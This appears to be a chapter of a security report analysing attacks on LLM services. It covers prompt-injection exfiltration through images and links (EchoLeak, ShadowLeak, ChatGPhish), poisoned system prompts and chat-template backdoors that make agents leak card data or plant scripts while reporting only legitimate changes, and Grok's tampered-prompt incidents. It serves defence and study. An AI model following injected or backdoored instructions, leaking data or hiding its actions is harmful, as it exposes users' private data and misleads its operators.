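The severity scores for these flaws are a poor guide to which one an operator should fear most. ChatterMate's flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 and Discourse's scored 5.1, although the Discourse flaw led straight to administrators. The scores aren't directly comparable because they come from different versions of the scoring system. They also describe the software in general and leave out what an operator knows about a particular forum, such as how many moderators it has and what each of them can change.

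The records also don't show that anyone suffered an attack. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation of the Discourse flaw as "none" in the official record, MITRE's *Discourse has Stored XSS in AI Triage Automation* (2026). For new-api, it listed "poc" in MITRE's *CVE-2026-25802*, meaning that a public proof of concept existed. CISA assessed the Discourse flaw within a day of its publication and new-api's within three days. That left victims little time to notice an attack, and administrators who were slow to update could still have been attacked months later.

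It is equally hard to estimate from these cases how common such vulnerabilities are. Researchers choose which chatbots to test, and they have little to publish when a chatbot's renderer turns out to be sound. The open-source projects may look worse than commercial services partly because they publish numbered advisories, whereas Yellow.ai fixed its chatbot without a public acknowledgement.

### Images that carry data out

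An attacker can also take data from a conversation without running a script, by getting the model to put private text in the address of an image that the browser fetches automatically. The attack works even if no image appears.

Quarkslab found this flaw in the same medical service before it found the script injection. A prompt could make the chatbot put a summary of a patient's medical data into an image address, but the attacker would first have had to persuade the patient to paste in the prompt. Quarkslab considered the flaw worth reporting but kept looking for something more serious.

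EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could be exploited without the victim pasting anything. To answer an employee's question, Copilot searches their email, files and chat history and gives the relevant material to the model. That material can include email from outside the company. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the first-hand account from Aim Labs, the research team that found the flaw.

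The attacker sent the employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The email contained instructions to put the most sensitive information the model had into the address of an image. The employee's browser requested the image as soon as the answer appeared. The email could also contain an instruction not to cite it as a source, which left the employee without an obvious clue to the attack.

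Microsoft had several defences, and the researchers got past all of them. A classifier that looks for prompt injection missed the email because the email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Copilot removed links to outside websites, but its filter recognised only some of the ways to write a link in Markdown. The page's CSP allowed images only from approved domains, but one of those domains belonged to Microsoft Teams and hosted a service that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser therefore contacted only a Microsoft server, which passed the data to the attacker.

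The CSP worked as written, but approving a domain approves every service on it, including forwarding services that the policy's writer may never have heard of. Copilot's list of approved domains had dozens of entries, many with wildcards that allowed any subdomain.

EchoLeak, which Aim Labs calls a zero-click attack, required the employee to use Copilot but not to click on anything. SC Media points out that in Aim's demonstration video, the victim asks about a subject that appears in the attacker's email. Ravia explains that an attacker can improve the odds by sending one long email on many workplace subjects, so that more questions retrieve some part of it.

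Sources also disagree somewhat about how new the attack was. Ravia presents it as the first practical attack on an LLM application that adversaries could weaponize. The programmer and writer Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". Earlier cases support him on the basic method. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in the same Copilot, reported in February 2024, that also began with an email and ended with private data in a web address. That attack hid the data in a link as invisible characters, and the victim had to click the link. EchoLeak improved on this by using an image that loads automatically, so the victim did not have to click.

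Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft also reported no known exploitation against customers. Ravia makes the stronger claim that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. The evidence for either claim would be in Microsoft's records, where the attack might have been hard to spot because it used an ordinary email and an ordinary request for an image. But Microsoft runs the service centrally, so it could search its records far more thoroughly than the scattered operators of Discourse forums could search theirs.

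Fixing the renderer doesn't prevent every data leak of this kind. The attack using Shadowleak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, also began with an email, which contained hidden instructions to find sensitive data in a connected Gmail account. Deep Research can visit web pages itself, so it sent the data out by opening the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request might not appear in the victim's browser or in the employer's monitoring. The browser's CSP couldn't have blocked the request because the browser never made it. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August. The paper treats the attack as a demonstration, without evidence of a campaign against real victims.

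These attacks are awkward for developers because chatbots are supposed to display images and links. A sanitiser that removes every script may leave an ordinary image untouched. Amazon faced a similar leak in its Q for Business assistant and stopped displaying links, which works but makes the assistant less useful to users who want to open a source. Marlow could probably do without outside images in its chatbot's answers, but its customers would miss the parcel-tracking link.

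### Links under a trusted name

A link can also do harm by deceiving the person who clicks it. Andi Ahmeti of Permiso Security reported in May 2026 that ChatGPT passed on links and images from a web page it had summarised. The Hacker News (2026) quotes him as saying that the renderer fetched the images automatically and displayed the links as "live, clickable elements inside the trusted assistant UI". Permiso called the technique ChatGPhish.

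Permiso describes a scenario in which an attacker adds a small amount of text to a web page that a user later asks ChatGPT to summarise. The summary contains the attacker's link, perhaps disguised as a warning about the user's account. A person who would ignore such a warning on an unfamiliar website might take it more seriously inside ChatGPT. If the summary loads an image from the attacker's server, the attacker learns that somebody has opened it and usually also learns the network address the request came from.

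eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) describes an attack that uses ChatGPT's interface to deliver someone else's message without breaking into ChatGPT. As with a false telephone number in Marlow's system prompt, the harm depends on the user acting on the text. Permiso showed that the link would appear, but a demonstration of the renderer can't establish whether people click such links more often than those in phishing emails.

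A criminal can exploit people's trust in a chatbot with even less effort by using its share feature as intended. The criminal asks the chatbot to write what looks like technical advice, works a harmful command or a false support number into the answer, and publishes the conversation. Because the page is on the chatbot company's own domain, even a cautious visitor may trust it, and a filter that checks links by domain may allow it. The criminal can email the link or advertise it to people searching for help with the same problem.

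An attack through this kind of shared page doesn't require a flaw in the renderer. Output encoding doesn't prevent it either, because the page still displays the harmful command as text, which the visitor then copies and runs.

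## Experiments on altered system prompts

An attacker profits from a tampered system prompt only if they get the altered text into use, the model follows it, and someone believes the answers or acts on them. Most experiments test only whether the model follows the text. The researchers write the altered prompt themselves, so they don't test whether an attacker could break in, and they usually score the answers against known facts rather than test whether people believe them.

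The model's compliance is still worth testing. A stolen manager's password is of little use against Marlow if the model ignores the new instructions.

### A definition that counts any change

Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, argue that security research had concentrated on what users type and what models reveal, and had neglected the system prompt. They assume an attacker who can already change that prompt. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that such a change requires control over how an operator runs the model, but no access to the training data or to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Guo and Cai compared the accuracy of four models before and after altering the prompt. They emphasise that the effect persists, which is expected because the same text accompanies every request.

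Their formal definition compares outputs. Write *f*(*p*, *x*) for the model's answer to a question *x* under the system prompt *p*, and *p*′ for the altered prompt. The alteration counts as poisoning when

*f*(*p*′, *x*) ≠ *f*(*p*, *x*)

or, in words, when the answer differs from the one that the original prompt would have produced.

Taken literally, this definition of poisoning is far too broad. If one of Marlow's managers corrects a spelling mistake in the prompt and the chatbot then greets Dana with "Good morning" instead of "Hello", the correction counts as poisoning. Even an edit with no effect can meet the definition, because a chatbot's wording is usually partly random and the same question may get two different answers.

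Comparing many answers under each prompt would account for the random variation, but it would not measure harm. Without a measure of harm, a new greeting counts as much as a wrong dose of medicine. The definition also ignores who made the change. Comparing outputs cannot show whether an edit was authorised, because that depends on the permissions of Marlow's staff.

Accuracy is a better measure, since a wrong answer is at least worse than a right one. But an attacker who wants to stay hidden will usually change the answers on one subject and leave the rest correct. Most people who ask about that subject don't know the right answer, and the correct answers on other subjects give customers and staff reason to keep trusting the chatbot.

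### Changing answers on one subject

In *PARASITE*, Pham and Le (2025) tried to produce this selective kind of tampering. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a useful-looking system prompt, such as one that makes a model act as a history tutor, on a prompt-sharing site. Somebody downloads it and uses it for all sorts of questions. It works normally until they ask about the attacker's chosen subject.

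The researchers wrote a program that searches for such prompts automatically, using only the model's responses. The program favours wordings that make the model answer the target question wrongly and other questions correctly. It first has a language model rewrite the whole prompt repeatedly, then makes small changes to individual words, including typos like those found in real prompts. The search cost about $2 per target.

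The program used 10 rewordings of the target question and 20 unrelated questions. Pham and Le then tested the finished prompt on 100 new rewordings and 1,000 new unrelated questions. They scored answers from 0 to 100 using F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. The table compares PARASITE's prompts with hand-written ones.

| Model | Target question: hand-written prompt | Target question: PARASITE prompt | Other questions: hand-written prompt | Other questions: PARASITE prompt |
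|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 54 | 33 | 73 | 64 |
| Llama2-13B | 97 | 33 | 85 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 100 | 28 | 52 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95 | 35 | 57 | 50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99 | 52 | 68 | 71 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100 | 69 | 69 | 61 |

The best result for the attacker was on GPT-4o-mini, where the score on the target questions fell by almost half and the answers to non-target questions got slightly better. To save money, Pham and Le used only 10 target questions for each of the two OpenAI models, compared with 100 for each of the others. On Llama2-13B, the score on non-target questions fell by 18 points, which any operator who measured quality would probably notice.

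Pham and Le summarise selectivity as the score on other questions minus the score on the targets. For GPT-4o-mini this is 71.4 − 52.4 = 19 points. For GPT-3.5-Turbo it is −8.5, meaning the model still scored higher on the targets than on other questions even after its target score had dropped by 30 points. This is partly because Pham and Le chose targets that each model originally answered correctly, so scores on the targets started higher than scores on the other questions.

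Giving the program more unrelated questions to protect didn't eliminate the damage to other answers. Pham and Le suggest that pushing a model towards a wrong answer on one subject also shifts its answers on related subjects. Larger Qwen models, up to 32 billion parameters, kept more of their general accuracy, which the researchers attribute to better instruction-following. If they are right, selective tampering could be harder to notice in more capable models.

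In a second test, the attacker wanted the model to give a particular wrong answer on subjects such as politics and health. When Qwen2.5-7B had to choose between two options, it scored 73 for matching the attacker's answer with PARASITE's prompt and 42 with a hand-written one. When it answered in its own words, the scores were 62 and 59. That three-point advantage is weak evidence that PARASITE's prompt had changed the model's reasoning about the subject, which is how Pham and Le interpret the free-form result.

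Much of the difficulty in this experiment comes from hiding the attack from people who read the prompt before adopting it. PARASITE's prompts must look like ordinary instructions and must not resemble the target question. Automated filters flagged fewer than 7% of them, although Pham and Le did not test whether human readers would notice anything wrong. Someone with write access to Marlow's prompt store has a much simpler task if nobody reviews the edits, because adding one plain sentence with a false telephone number would be enough.

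*PARASITE* (Pham and Le, 2026) appeared at a major language processing conference in July 2026, according to its publication record. Both OpenAI models it targeted were old by then, so its scores are a poor guide to how current models would behave.

### Instructions to mislead about health

A model that follows an instruction to answer trivia wrongly might still refuse to give dangerous advice. Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) tested this with health questions in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*. They instructed five models at the system level to answer incorrectly in a formal, scientific tone, then asked each model ten questions twice.

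Of the 100 answers, 88 contained health disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2-90B Vision and Grok Beta each gave false information in all 20 answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20. The falsehoods included claims that vaccines cause autism, that HIV spreads through the air and that garlic can replace antibiotics.

The 88% is a raw rate, with no comparison to the same models under ordinary instructions. This gap matters less here than it would for trivia questions, some of which models get wrong anyway. Models rarely recommend garlic in place of antibiotics without prompting, and an error rate of 20 out of 20 is hard to explain except by the instructions. However, each model answered only ten different questions, so Claude's 40% is a rough figure.

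The difference between Claude and the others suggests that training can give a model some protection against a hostile system prompt. But the other four results show that operators could not rely much on this protection in that generation of models. They also weaken the case that attackers would be limited to small changes that no model has reason to refuse, such as a false telephone number.

Modi and colleagues also found that they could build a similar chatbot in OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish customised versions of ChatGPT. They then searched the store for public chatbots that seemed to give out disinformation. The trade publication RT's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail to Stop Health Disinformation* reports a 97% rate of disinformation among publicly available chatbots. Since the researchers were looking for chatbots that gave out disinformation, the figure probably describes the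 ones they found and is weak evidence about the store as a whole.

Some of the same researchers tested newer systems between November 27 and 30, 2025, using 90 prompts on six consumer products (Modi, Alex and colleagues, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*). ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini were vulnerable to indirect requests, such as those disguised as stories.

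The two studies put the attacker in different places. In the earlier one, where GPT-4o failed every time, the researchers wrote the system-level instructions themselves. The later one seems to have used requests typed by an ordinary user into a finished product, which comes with its maker's own system prompt and filters. ChatGPT's resistance to a hostile user therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had fixed the problem, and it is weak evidence of how the underlying model would treat a hostile operator or an intruder who writes in the operator's place.

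Both studies measured what the models wrote. Neither measured whether a patient would believe it.

### Whether people respond

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested the altered chatbots in a randomised trial with 502 participants. Each participant talked to one of 12 chatbots, with about 42 people per chatbot. The chatbots combined four system prompts with three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The models were Mistral 7B and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.

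The first of the four prompts was the default and served as the control. The second told the model to ask openly for personal information in every exchange. The third had it give the user something useful before asking. The fourth added empathy, reassurance and stories about other people's experiences, so that the questions would feel like part of a friendly conversation.

Because of their safety training, the models refused when the researchers simply told them to ask for personal information. The researchers overcame this by rewording the prompt until the models complied, without changing anything else.

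The malicious chatbots collected significantly more personal information than the benign ones. The friendly approach collected the most, although Zhan and colleagues had predicted that offering something useful first would work best. The friendly chatbot also aroused little suspicion, and participants' ratings of its privacy risks were in many respects close to those of the benign chatbot. Chatbots built on the larger model seemed to extract more information without changing people's impressions much.

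"Significantly" here means that the difference was too large to put down to chance. An operator can't tell from this how many extra details an attacker would get. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium effect (*f* = 0.25), meaning that the averages of the groups vary about a quarter as much as individuals do within a group. The effects they observed could be larger or smaller than this planning target.

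Part of the gap between the malicious and benign chatbots must come from asking, since the default prompt didn't instruct the benign chatbot to collect anything and people usually give more information when asked. The comparison between the blunt and friendly chatbots is more revealing, because both asked and only their manner differed. For a company like Marlow, though, the effect of asking may be more worrying. Its customers expect a delivery chatbot to ask for their name and address, so an altered prompt could make it ask for a little more without any friendly stories.

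The participants came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid research, and each had completed at least 500 earlier tasks. They used a web page hosted by a university. They may have confided more readily in a research project than customers would in a company, or been more guarded because they knew somebody would study their answers. Because the researchers assigned people to chatbots at random, neither bias should favour one chatbot over another, but either could make the amount people disclosed differ from that in a real attack.

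The trial comes closest to testing the human part of system-prompt tampering, but it tests only disclosure. People who tell a sympathetic chatbot their age might not ring a false telephone number or stop taking a medicine on its advice. The trial also assumes an attacker who builds a chatbot and waits for visitors, as anyone can on several public platforms. It did not measure the advantage an intruder would gain from an established service's name and existing customers by altering that service's prompt.

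### Altered chat templates

An attacker can also change the instructions a model receives without editing the stored system prompt. A model reads its input as one continuous stream of text. On every request, a small program called the chat template combines the system prompt, the user's question and the earlier answers into that stream and marks where each part begins. Developers who download open-weight models often get the template in the same file as the weights.

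Volunteers produce many of these files. They compress the original maker's model to run on cheaper computers and republish it, commonly in the GGUF format. In Fogel and colleagues' threat model, the attacker is one of these redistributors and alters the template before republishing the file. The attacker needs no password and never accesses the victim's servers.

The altered template contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that starts only under a chosen condition. Given the same conversation, it produces exactly the same text as the original template unless the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase, in which case it places an extra instruction ahead of the operator's system prompt. A tester who never typed the phrase would see no change in what the model receives, and would find no poisoning under Guo and Cai's definition unless random variation produced some.

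Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families. When a question included a trigger phrase, the altered template told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. The phrase was a polite request that a user might add to a question anyway. They compared the original and altered templates, each with and without the phrase, on 500 factual questions per condition, for a total of about 36,000 answers.

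With the backdoor active, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, the model correctly answered "a priest" before the backdoor was activated, but "a doctor" afterward. Both answers are fluent and believable, so a reader would need to know the correct one already to spot the false one. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 answered only 0.2% of the questions correctly, so a large model was no safer.

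In the conditions that should have been harmless, accuracy moved by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. For GPT-OSS it moved by 6 points, more than one would expect from the paper's statement that ordinary questions showed no measurable loss. The backdoor did not cause these differences. Without the phrase, the altered template sends the model exactly the same text as the original, so any difference between the two must come from chance. With the original template, any difference between the conditions with and without the phrase must come from chance or from the phrase itself.

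The researchers also used the template to instruct models to include a web address chosen by the attacker. Models did so about 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in an HTML comment, which browsers don't display, and 67% when it was encoded. They never included it in the other conditions. Browsers don't fetch addresses in comments, so the 81% figure is evidence that models complied, but not that readers would be harmed.

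*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* extends the attack to agents, systems in which a model takes actions as well as writing text. In one demonstration, a shopping agent on a mock website received a made-up customer's payment details. The trigger was wording that appears on checkout pages, so the customer didn't need to type anything unusual. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the card number and security code to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as normal. It sent nothing in three trials that never reached a checkout.

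In the other demonstration, an altered prompt led to script injection. When a developer used the trigger phrase, a coding agent inserted a link to an attacker's script into the web application it was building, and described only its legitimate changes. When a person opened the finished application, the script ran in their browser and sent out session data, including a token that gave access to a development environment. Output encoding in the agent's chat window would not have helped, because the link was in a file the developer intended to publish as code.

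These demonstrations consisted of a few trials in which the researchers played every role. Their larger tests used two standard sets of agent tasks and three models. On the first set, AgentDojo, the backdoor achieved the attacker's goal in 61% of cases with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B, compared with less than 1% when the backdoor was inactive. Qwen's rate was lower because it often kept to the user's task or ran out of space for its reasoning before acting, not because it refused.

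On the second set, GPT-OSS-20B chose the attacker's tool in 33.5% of cases with the backdoor active. It also chose that tool in 17.2% of control cases, probably because the tool's description sounded useful. The backdoor therefore accounts for only about half of the 33.5%.

*BadTemplate* (2026) applies the same basic method, in which the template inserts a hidden instruction into the system prompt, to models that sort texts into categories. The method threatens operators who run downloaded models. If Marlow buys answers from a large provider, it has no template to check, but it still depends on whoever prepares the text for the model. A relay that secretly substituted a downloaded model could also introduce an altered template.

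### Getting the altered text into use

Fogel and colleagues tested part of the attacker's route to the victim and report that their altered files passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models. The test did not measure how many developers would download a model from an unknown redistributor when a popular copy is available. In April 2026 the site held about 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct chat templates. Most copies therefore share a template with many others, so an altered template might be easier to find than the number of files suggests.

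Some companies let software revise their prompts, which gives attackers another route into the prompt store besides stolen passwords and flawed admin pages. The software tries a prompt, collects scores for the answers and writes an improved version. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Vulnerabilities of LLM-based Optimizers*, found that these systems were substantially more vulnerable to manipulated feedback than to manipulated questions alone.

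If Marlow used such a tool and took its scores from customers' ratings, an attacker might influence the next prompt by opening accounts and rating answers dishonestly. The altered text would enter the prompt store through the approved process, and an edit log would record only a routine revision by the tool.

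## Incidents in deployed services: altered prompts and altered chat code

In the experiments on altered prompts, the researchers knew exactly what the model had received and when. When somebody changes the prompt of a live service, outsiders usually see only the answers and have to infer the change from them. The best-documented cases concern Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X, which xAI owned in 2025, could tag Grok in a post and get a public reply that anyone could save as a screenshot.

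### Grok's off-topic answers in May 2025

On May 14, 2025, a baseball podcast's account asked Grok for a Baltimore Orioles player's statistics. Grok gave a figure, then discussed attacks on white farmers in South Africa and whether they amounted to genocide, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*. The claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa is a conspiracy theory that Musk has often promoted. Other users got the same digression after asking about software or pictures of scenery, according to Fortune (2025). When people complained that an answer was off topic, Grok apologised and returned to the subject, The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports.

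The change affected the subject of Grok's answers more than their conclusions. The reply about baseball ended by noting that mainstream analyses had found no conclusive evidence of genocide. Grok also exposed the change in other posts, quoted in Futurism's *Grok AI Went Off the Rails After Someone Tampered With Its Code* (2025), where it wrote that it had been instructed to accept the genocide as real and that this conflicted with its design to give evidence-based answers.

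Before xAI gave any explanation, two computer scientists told 404 Media that the system prompt was a likely cause. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta reasoned that a more careful change to the model itself would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer to make. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech thought that extra training gone wrong could also have had a similar effect.

In a statement released late on Thursday and reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI attributed the incident to an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had circumvented xAI's review process for prompt changes. If the statement is accurate, this was system-prompt tampering on a service with a very large audience.

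xAI did not give an end time. 404 Media puts the episode at "a few hours", but also describes it as lasting all afternoon, and even on the US East Coast the afternoon began about five hours after the edit. The altered prompt was therefore probably in use for longer than the press accounts suggest, with fewer people awake to notice it at first.

Without an end time for the edit, it is unclear whether it affected another of Grok's answers. On Thursday, May 15, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests this may have been a side effect of the same edit, which reportedly also told Grok to distrust mainstream accounts. But if xAI had restored the prompt on Wednesday, the edit was no longer in force when Grok gave that answer. As of May 19, xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected.

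### What is known only from xAI

Outsiders saw the answers, and reporters at several publications confirmed the pattern. The record is incomplete because many of the replies were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Only xAI has reported when the edit was made and that it circumvented review.

xAI did not publish the altered text in its statement. The version in circulation came from Grok, which gave it to the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci when she asked. Platformer warns against trusting it, since chatbots make things up. Grok's version does fit both the answers and xAI's description, so it is probably right in outline, but it is poor evidence of the exact wording.

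xAI did not identify who made the change. Its promise to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review" strongly implies that an employee was responsible, but an intruder with an employee's password would also have circumvented the review. The phrase "rogue employee" comes from a joking reply by Grok, which is not evidence of who edited the prompt unless Grok had been given that information. A later article, The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, nevertheless states as fact that a staffer added the text. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person had gained such extensive access or why nobody noticed at first.

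xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone could comment on each change, to add further checks on employees' edits, and to set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed. Futurism notes that no regulation obliged xAI to keep these promises. In July, US lawmakers were still asking which checks it had put in place (Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

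### Unauthorised edits and authorised mistakes

The lawmakers had a new reason to ask, because Grok had just produced far worse answers. xAI had also reported an unapproved edit in February, so by July Grok's instructions had changed notably at least four times, though not all of the changes were unauthorised.

| Date in 2025 | What changed | Did xAI authorise it? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
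| February | An instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | No, according to xAI | Users read the system prompt |
| May 14 | An instruction to give a specific response on a political topic | No, according to xAI | Users saw off-topic answers |
| Weekend of July 5–6 | An instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims | Apparently yes | The instruction was in Grok's published prompt |
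| July 7 | A code update that brought obsolete instructions back into use | Apparently the update, but not its effect on the prompt | Users saw antisemitic answers |

xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin explained the February edit in posts on X, quoted by Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had changed the prompt, thinking it would help, without asking anyone for confirmation. Users could read Grok's system prompt, so they spotted the instruction, and xAI removed it. Babuschkin took this as evidence that the system was working.

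Babuschkin was right that a readable prompt is valuable, because an instruction that only leaves two names out of some answers is much harder to notice than a lecture on South Africa in reply to a question about baseball. But a single employee had still managed to change the answers for everyone. In his account, Babuschkin did not mention the review process that xAI said in May already existed. Either xAI introduced it after February, or the employee bypassed it then too.

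Removing the instruction did not fully restore the old answers. The Decoder reports that in tests in April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said that the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspects that xAI was also using other controls, such as further training. A newer version of the model or different search results might also explain the change. An operator who restores a prompt after an attack may therefore not get the old answers back.

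### The July failure and its two explanations

On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and described how to break into an X user's house and assault him. The early explanation was the authorised prompt edit from the previous weekend. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) points to the instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the instruction the same day.

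xAI then gave a different cause, a code update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Lily Lim, its head of legal affairs, wrote in a letter to lawmakers obtained by Jewish Insider that the update had accidentally activated obsolete instructions, which made the bot mirror the tone and views of the posts it was answering. She said that the model was unaffected and that the fault lay in the bot's "integration layer" on X, which is part of what we call the output-handling layer.

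Willison (2025) reproduces the instructions that xAI singled out. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said it found them by running experiments with parts of the prompt removed.

On this account, the program that assembled the model's input added old text to it, so nobody had to edit the stored system prompt. Checking the prompt store might have revealed nothing, as with a dishonest relay or an altered chat template.

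The public prompt repository failed in the same way. Willison (2026) notes on his blog that the language xAI blamed never appeared in its published prompts, which xAI updated by hand. People who read the published version on July 7 would have known about the instruction on politically incorrect claims but not the one to copy a user's tone. The remedy xAI promised in May gave readers an accurate view of Grok's instructions only if xAI published everything the model received.

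The two explanations are compatible, since both sets of instructions seem to have been active on the morning of July 8. xAI's explanation is more specific, but it relies on internal experiments, and the company had an interest in blaming a bug instead of a deliberate change in editorial policy. Hostile users also contributed. NPR describes neo-Nazi accounts goading the chatbot, and an instruction to match the tone of a post would have made the goading more effective.

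Willison also quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt alone could be responsible because, he argued, a small edit couldn't push other companies' models into such behaviour. Training surely matters, but Bicking may overestimate how well other companies' models resist, since most of the models in the health-disinformation experiments complied every time. Those experiments did not cover racist abuse, which developers may have trained their models harder to refuse.

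xAI gave the duration this time. The update was active for about 16 hours, until the company switched off the bot on the afternoon of July 8. By its own account, it observed the bad answers only that morning. It had promised round-the-clock monitoring less than eight weeks before.

A model's old answers can influence it long after the fault that caused them is gone, because they can be retrieved from the web. Willison quotes xAI's explanation of one such problem with Grok 4, released that same week. When users asked the new model for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral posts about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its answer. xAI then added an instruction not to trust outside sources about the model's identity.

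### McKinsey's Lilli

The security firm CodeWall reported that it could have changed the prompts of Lilli, McKinsey's internal chatbot, but didn't. In *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, CodeWall says it pointed an autonomous AI agent at McKinsey's systems on February 28, 2026, without giving it a password. The agent found 22 endpoints (addresses at which a program accepts requests) that did not require a login. One had a SQL injection flaw, meaning that part of a request could become part of a database command. CodeWall claims that within two hours the agent had "full read and write access" to the entire production database.

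That database held the system prompts and 46.5 million plaintext chat messages. CodeWall argues that an attacker could have rewritten the prompts with a single database command to skew the financial advice that consultants relied on or remove the chatbot's restrictions. It reports no such change and says it limited its testing to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw.

The claim about prompts is therefore about what an attacker could have done. It is plausible, but an injection flaw alone does not prove it, because whether an attacker can use the flaw to rewrite a separate table depends on the kind of command they can insert and on the permissions of the account the application uses. CodeWall did not publish the requests its agent sent, so D'Angelo concludes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the public record supports the general outline of the incident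 but does not independently prove every count or step.

CodeWall counted 95 "configs", including both system prompts and model settings, across 12 types of model. But Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) refers to 95 system prompts, all of them writable, and a security director quoted by The Stack gives the same figure. CodeWall's post does not break down the total, so the number of system prompts could be smaller.

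McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and told The Stack that it had fixed it within hours. It also said that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or clients' confidential information. This is hard to reconcile with CodeWall's account of messages about strategy and client work becoming readable in bulk. The difference between having access to data and taking it may partly explain the conflict. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, the security analyst Edward Kiledjian thinks CodeWall probably found a serious flaw, but that its post blurs this difference and overstates what it demonstrated.

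CodeWall had good commercial reasons to give a dramatic account. It sells automated security testing, including tests of prompts, which its post calls "the new Crown Jewel assets". The post ends by inviting organisations to get in touch. However, CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before the two companies agreed on a publication date. If so, McKinsey could have objected to outright errors. The only evidence for this review is Price's word, and he did not list the amendments.

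McKinsey and CodeWall agree that the flaw existed and was repaired, so these are the best-supported facts. The forensic finding comes from McKinsey, whose statement does not name the forensics firm. The data counts and the claim that prompts could be rewritten come from CodeWall. McKinsey's statement does not address the prompts, although Wharton recommends asking after any such breach whether somebody altered the model's behaviour. McKinsey could have found no evidence of stolen client data without checking whether the model's behaviour had been altered.

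### Whether a changed prompt leaves a trace

CodeWall writes that, unlike a compromised server, a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". If this were generally true, an operator could never rule out tampering after a break-in.

The usual monitoring software, which watches for altered files or unfamiliar programs, may not detect a change to a row in a database. The developers' record of code changes won't show it either, because the code is the same.

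But whether the edit leaves a trace depends on how the operator has configured the database and the servers in front of it. A database can record every command that changes data, along with the account that sent it. Many also keep a log of recent changes for crash recovery, though often not for long. A web server's log may show an unusual burst of requests to one address, even if it omits their contents. An investigator can also compare last week's prompt with today's if the operator keeps backups. At Marlow, anyone who checked the nightly backup could find the new complaints number the next morning.

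Anyone watching would probably have noticed CodeWall's attack, because its agent made 15 attempts that drew error messages from the database, and many monitoring systems check for repeated errors. Attributing a prompt change to an attacker is harder. If the attacker makes the change through a flaw in the application, the database may log it under the application's own account, and an operator who sees the entry might mistake it for a routine change by a manager.

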